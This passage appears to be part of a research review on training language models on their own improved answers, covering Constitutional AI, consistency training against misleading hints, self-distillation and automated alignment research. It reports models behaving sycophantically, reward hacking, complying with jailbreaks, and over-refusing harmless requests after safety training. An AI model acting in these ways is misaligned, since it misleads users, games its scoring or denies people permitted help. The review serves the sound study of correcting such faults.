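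L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x, hint)], with y drawn from p_θ₀(y | x)

where x is the question and θ₀ stands for the starting model's weights. The hint is in the prompt during training but not when the model writes the answer.

The added information is a person's decision that the user's preference shouldn't affect the answer. No one gives the model the correct answers, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Making this decision takes much less work than writing an answer key, because one decision covers thousands of questions. Test feedback plays a similar role in Re-ReST, since the reflector receives it and the agent later trains without it.

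The clean prompt also limits how much the method can correct. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a hint and 50 right with a hint toward a wrong option. Perfect training would raise the hinted score only to 80, because the training set includes the 20 answers that are wrong even without the hint.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used written principles to make Anthropic's chatbot less harmful without human labels for harmful answers. The first stage trains the model on its own corrections.

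1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. Asked for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The developers ask the model to point out anything harmful in its reply. It answers that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it now advises against the plan.
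4. The model criticises and rewrites the reply three more times. Each round uses a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts and the revisions, leaving out the first reply and the critiques.

The revisions resemble the corrections from Re-ReST's untrained reflector. Nobody had fine-tuned the model to write them, but its prompts contained worked examples. Bai and colleagues added the examples because the model sometimes wrote a critique when they wanted a revision. Unlike Re-ReST, the method did not check the quality of a revision before adding it to the training set.

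The data came from 182,831 provocative prompts, about a quarter of them written by people and the rest by a model. Four revisions per prompt produced about 731,000 revised replies. The researchers also added ordinary answers to the data to preserve helpfulness, two for each of 135,296 harmless requests.

Crowdworkers then held conversations with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They judged the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm. It was less helpful than both. The reduction in harm held on new prompts, since the crowdworkers wrote their own, but these were similar in kind to the training prompts.

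The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the first replies. For large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference, so most of the improvement probably came from the principle in the prompt. This may explain why revision helped here but lowered accuracy in the reasoning experiments of Huang and colleagues. A model can make a reply more cautious without finding a specific error, but it has to find the mistake to correct a calculation. Each further revision also scored lower on helpfulness, so the process brought replies closer to the principle without making them better in general.

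In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies, and the developers used its preferences for reinforcement learning. This reduced harm further, but models trained for too long became harsh or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to provocative prompts.

### A smaller model that learned to repeat itself

The original experiments used models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the method with Llama 3-8B. The model first learned to follow instructions, then trained on about 10,000 of its own revised replies. Zhang replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO on about 5,000 pairs of replies, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful reply in each pair.

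The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the average dropped from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

The final model also got stuck repeating sentences such as "Have a great day! :)" at the end of some replies. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. The principles concerned harm, so a revision could satisfy them and still end in a row of emojis. The model seems to have learned the repetition because nobody filtered it out of the data. Zhang calls this model collapse, but it happened without repeated rounds of training on generated text.

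Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but the experiment is weak evidence for that because Zhang tested only one size of model and didn't retrain it on cleaned revisions. The reduction in harm also can't be credited entirely to the model's own data, since GPT-4o supplied the preferences and Zhang tested the model only after both stages.

### Training against a misleading hint

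Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to related prompts. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version that adds a hint to the training prompt. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer questions without a hint, then added one to each question, in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original answer. Half of these 10,000 examples included step-by-step reasoning. They also trained the model on 10,000 of its own responses to ordinary instructions, which helped to preserve its general abilities.

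A control model was trained on the same kind of self-written answers, but without hints in the prompts, to separate the effect of the hint from the effect of self-training. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, the table shows how often the model changed its answer.

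| Source of bias | Before training | Self-training control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer already placed in the model's reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square that marked right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
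| Bets judged by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two answers being compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

All the tests used tasks absent from training. Consistency training cut the bias it targeted by 86% and the other eight biases by 37% on average. The control, plain self-training on clean answers, cut them by 28% and 12%, so self-training alone accounts for less than half of the improvement.

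The method also reduced errors that a reader would struggle to detect. Chua and colleagues read 971 explanations of answers to MMLU questions. Before training, 27.2% used coherent reasoning to support an answer influenced by the hint, compared with 15.1% afterwards. Checking such explanations for logical gaps would probably miss the hint's influence, but comparing answers with and without the hint reveals it.

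The side effects were small on ordinary questions, where accuracy without hints fell from 62.9% to 61.5% and the control's fell slightly further. But on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake exactly, accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model may have learned to ignore some text it should have followed.

The method is limited for answer-order bias because a prompt that compares two answers has to put one of them first, which leaves no unbiased version of the prompt to learn from. Training against hints didn't reduce this bias, nor did it make answers more consistent when the researchers rephrased a question.

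### Fresh answers and older ones

Developers often reuse training answers from an earlier model. Irpan and colleagues compared training on such answers with training on answers that the current model wrote in response to clean prompts. In their sycophancy experiment, the older answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided a user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

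| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | Older answers | Fresh answers | MMLU: before | Older answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

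Training on fresh answers reduced sycophancy in all five models with little change in accuracy. Training on older answers made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic and lowered its MMLU score by 24 points. The older answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model from another developer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data's age from the effect of its quality.

A second experiment, on jailbreaks, came closer to doing so. Jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in text such as a role-play to get around a model's refusal. The older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

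| Model | Attacks succeed: before | Older answers | Fresh answers | Harmless answered: before | Older answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 3.9 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 81.9 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 87.5 | 73.1 |

Fresh answers had no consistent advantage. For each model, the dataset that blocked more attacks also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the two datasets mainly seem to differ in how strongly they taught refusal. The fresh dataset included only requests that the model refused without the jailbreak, so every example taught the model to refuse. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests would fix this, but they didn't test it. Successful attacks also fell for requests outside the training set and for some new kinds of jailbreak.

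Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activity instead of its output. It reduces the squared distance between the model's activity on the clean prompt and its activity on the prompt with the hint. ACT worked about as well as output training against sycophancy. On Gemini it blocked far fewer jailbreaks than output training, leaving 52.2% of attacks successful, but the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests.

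### When the clean answer has the same fault

Consistency training can strengthen a fault already present in the clean answers. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their jailbreak data to avoid this. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

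Reward hacking fell, but sycophancy rose. Among models with up to 20 billion parameters, ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, by an average of 55 percentage points, and the hint-based method of Chua and colleagues reduced it by 49. Sycophancy rose by 19 points with ACT and 10 with the hint-based method. It rose in 18 of 20 ACT runs and 13 of 20 hint-based runs, so only the ACT increase is clearly more than chance. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so the training targets contained sycophancy too.

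One of the seven methods resembles an untrained reflector. The model drafts an answer, revises it when instructed to review and improve it, and then trains on the revision. The instruction includes no principle for what to improve. This method raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, whereas training on the model's unrevised answers changed it by only −0.7 points. An instruction to improve an answer can therefore amplify a bias if the model treats more agreement with the user as an improvement.

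Sycophancy increased mainly in base models. Consistency training hardly changed it in Llama models that had already learned to follow instructions. But a method that removes the fault it targets can still make a model less safe in other ways. Almost every run tested for compliance with harmful requests became more compliant, with the average score rising from 0.003 to 0.113.

The same limit should apply to stereotypes. Developers could remove a person's gender from a question, collect the model's answer, and train the model to give that answer when gender is mentioned. Its answers would then differ less between men and women. But if the model describes every nurse as a woman when the question doesn't give a gender, the answers used for training would contain that stereotype. Falsehoods that the model has learned would carry over in the same way.

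### Does the model learn when to trust a hint?

An ideal correction would make a model resist a user's wrong suggestions but still accept right ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four kinds of consistency training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none taught this distinction. On questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, training reduced the influence of suggesting the right answer about as much as the influence of suggesting a different wrong answer.

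The training data helps to explain this. The suggestion was right in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but Gemma's own clean answer disagreed with it in 144 of those, so the training taught Gemma to reject most of the correct suggestions. Using the correct answers to choose better targets didn't solve the problem, because it mostly made Gemma less resistant to good and bad suggestions alike. Gupta and colleagues suggest a more promising approach is reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, with hints that are right half the time.

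The correction also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When the test hints did too, every method removed at least 80% of the harmful influence. When the test hints came after the answer options, ACT and a related method that trains the model's attention removed only 14–28%. Placing hints at several positions during training, as Chua and colleagues had done, made the hint-based method work at more positions, but on Llama it became less effective against hints before the question.

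In these tests, the model answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length. The results suggest that the training suppresses the influence of a hint without removing its cause. A few of the model's attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the text, carry hints to the answer. Resetting those heads to the state they have when there is no hint corrected 60–91% of the errors that hints still caused after training.

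Fine-tuning Gemma on its own clean answers, without hints in the prompts, made it follow the trained hint less often, with two thirds of the reduction that the hint-based method achieved. The same control made Llama follow hints more often. Later fine-tuning on harmless instructions undid 19–45% of the improvement in Gemma, but the untreated model also became more susceptible to hints, so most of that loss may have been a general effect of further training.

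### Self-distillation and forgetting

In the methods so far, the better-informed model usually writes a complete answer before training. In on-policy self-distillation, the student, which is the model being trained, writes the answer from an ordinary prompt. The teacher, a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt, then computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student learns from its own current answers, including their mistakes, which should reduce distribution shift.

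*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies this idea to misleading hints. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers written in advance reduced the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 11.2%, while the on-policy method reduced it to 8.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning also caused a 28-point drop on MATH-500, a mathematics test, which the on-policy method largely avoided.

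Self-distillation can also protect a model's existing abilities when it learns something new. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's demonstration of the task. The student learned new tasks better than a model trained to imitate the demonstrations directly, and it lost less of its existing ability.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a version closer to Re-ReST, citing Dou and colleagues as a precedent. This version fine-tuned the student on the teacher's complete answers that had passed the check. It learned much less on a set of coding problems than the on-policy version, and its scores on general tests fell more. Adding the student's own early successes to the data lowered its coding accuracy. Re-ReST trains on both corrections and early successes, so this result, though limited to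 one coding task, suggests that its agent might do better with corrections alone or with on-policy training.

Giving a teacher extra information can also mislead the student. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can reduce mathematical performance by up to 40%. A teacher with a lot of information about a problem seldom expresses doubt, so the student learns to sound certain without having that information. The student improved quickly on problems like those in training but did worse on unfamiliar ones, where expressing uncertainty and changing course would have helped. Expressing less doubt could also weaken a model's ability to catch its own errors, since words such as "Wait" often introduce a correction.

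Safety instructions can similarly narrow the teacher's answers. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher given a list of safety principles wrote shorter, more cautious and less varied answers. As a remedy, it proposes first training the teacher on a mixture of safe and expressive answers. But the student doesn't always inherit such faults. In *SafeSteer* (2026), although the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, the student trained from it did not refuse too often.

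The better prompt still has to bring out behaviour the model already has. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested several instructions that told the teacher a request was harmful and that it had to refuse. Students improved more when the instruction more often switched the teacher from complying to refusing. A model might therefore improve less if earlier training had overwritten its knowledge of safety. Someone also has to know which requests are harmful before giving such an instruction. A separate classifier, Llama Guard, filtered the data and graded the results, so the method could have missed any harm that Llama Guard doesn't recognise.

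Training for the wrong goal can replace one bias with another. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trained models to treat opposing political requests alike. Rewarding only equal tone led the models to hedge and refuse. Rewarding only equal helpfulness made them argue uncritically for whatever position the user requested, and some political bias remained in their wording. Combining the two rewards prevented both behaviors.

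### An automated search for corrections

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that a model's own data can reduce its faults. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods for ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and social bias. The agents were not allowed to use answers written by themselves or by any larger model. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 74% used text written by the model being trained. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% had the model write answers that didn't give in to the user, then trained it on those answers.

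For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced most of the faults in longer conversations with an automated auditor. These results are stronger evidence than an improvement on a single test the agents had already seen. But in two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score.

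These results also relied on an outside check, because the agents used benchmark scores to decide which methods to keep, though no benchmark questions entered the training data. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The 74% figure covers all the proposals, so it doesn't show that the best method for social bias used the model's own text. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
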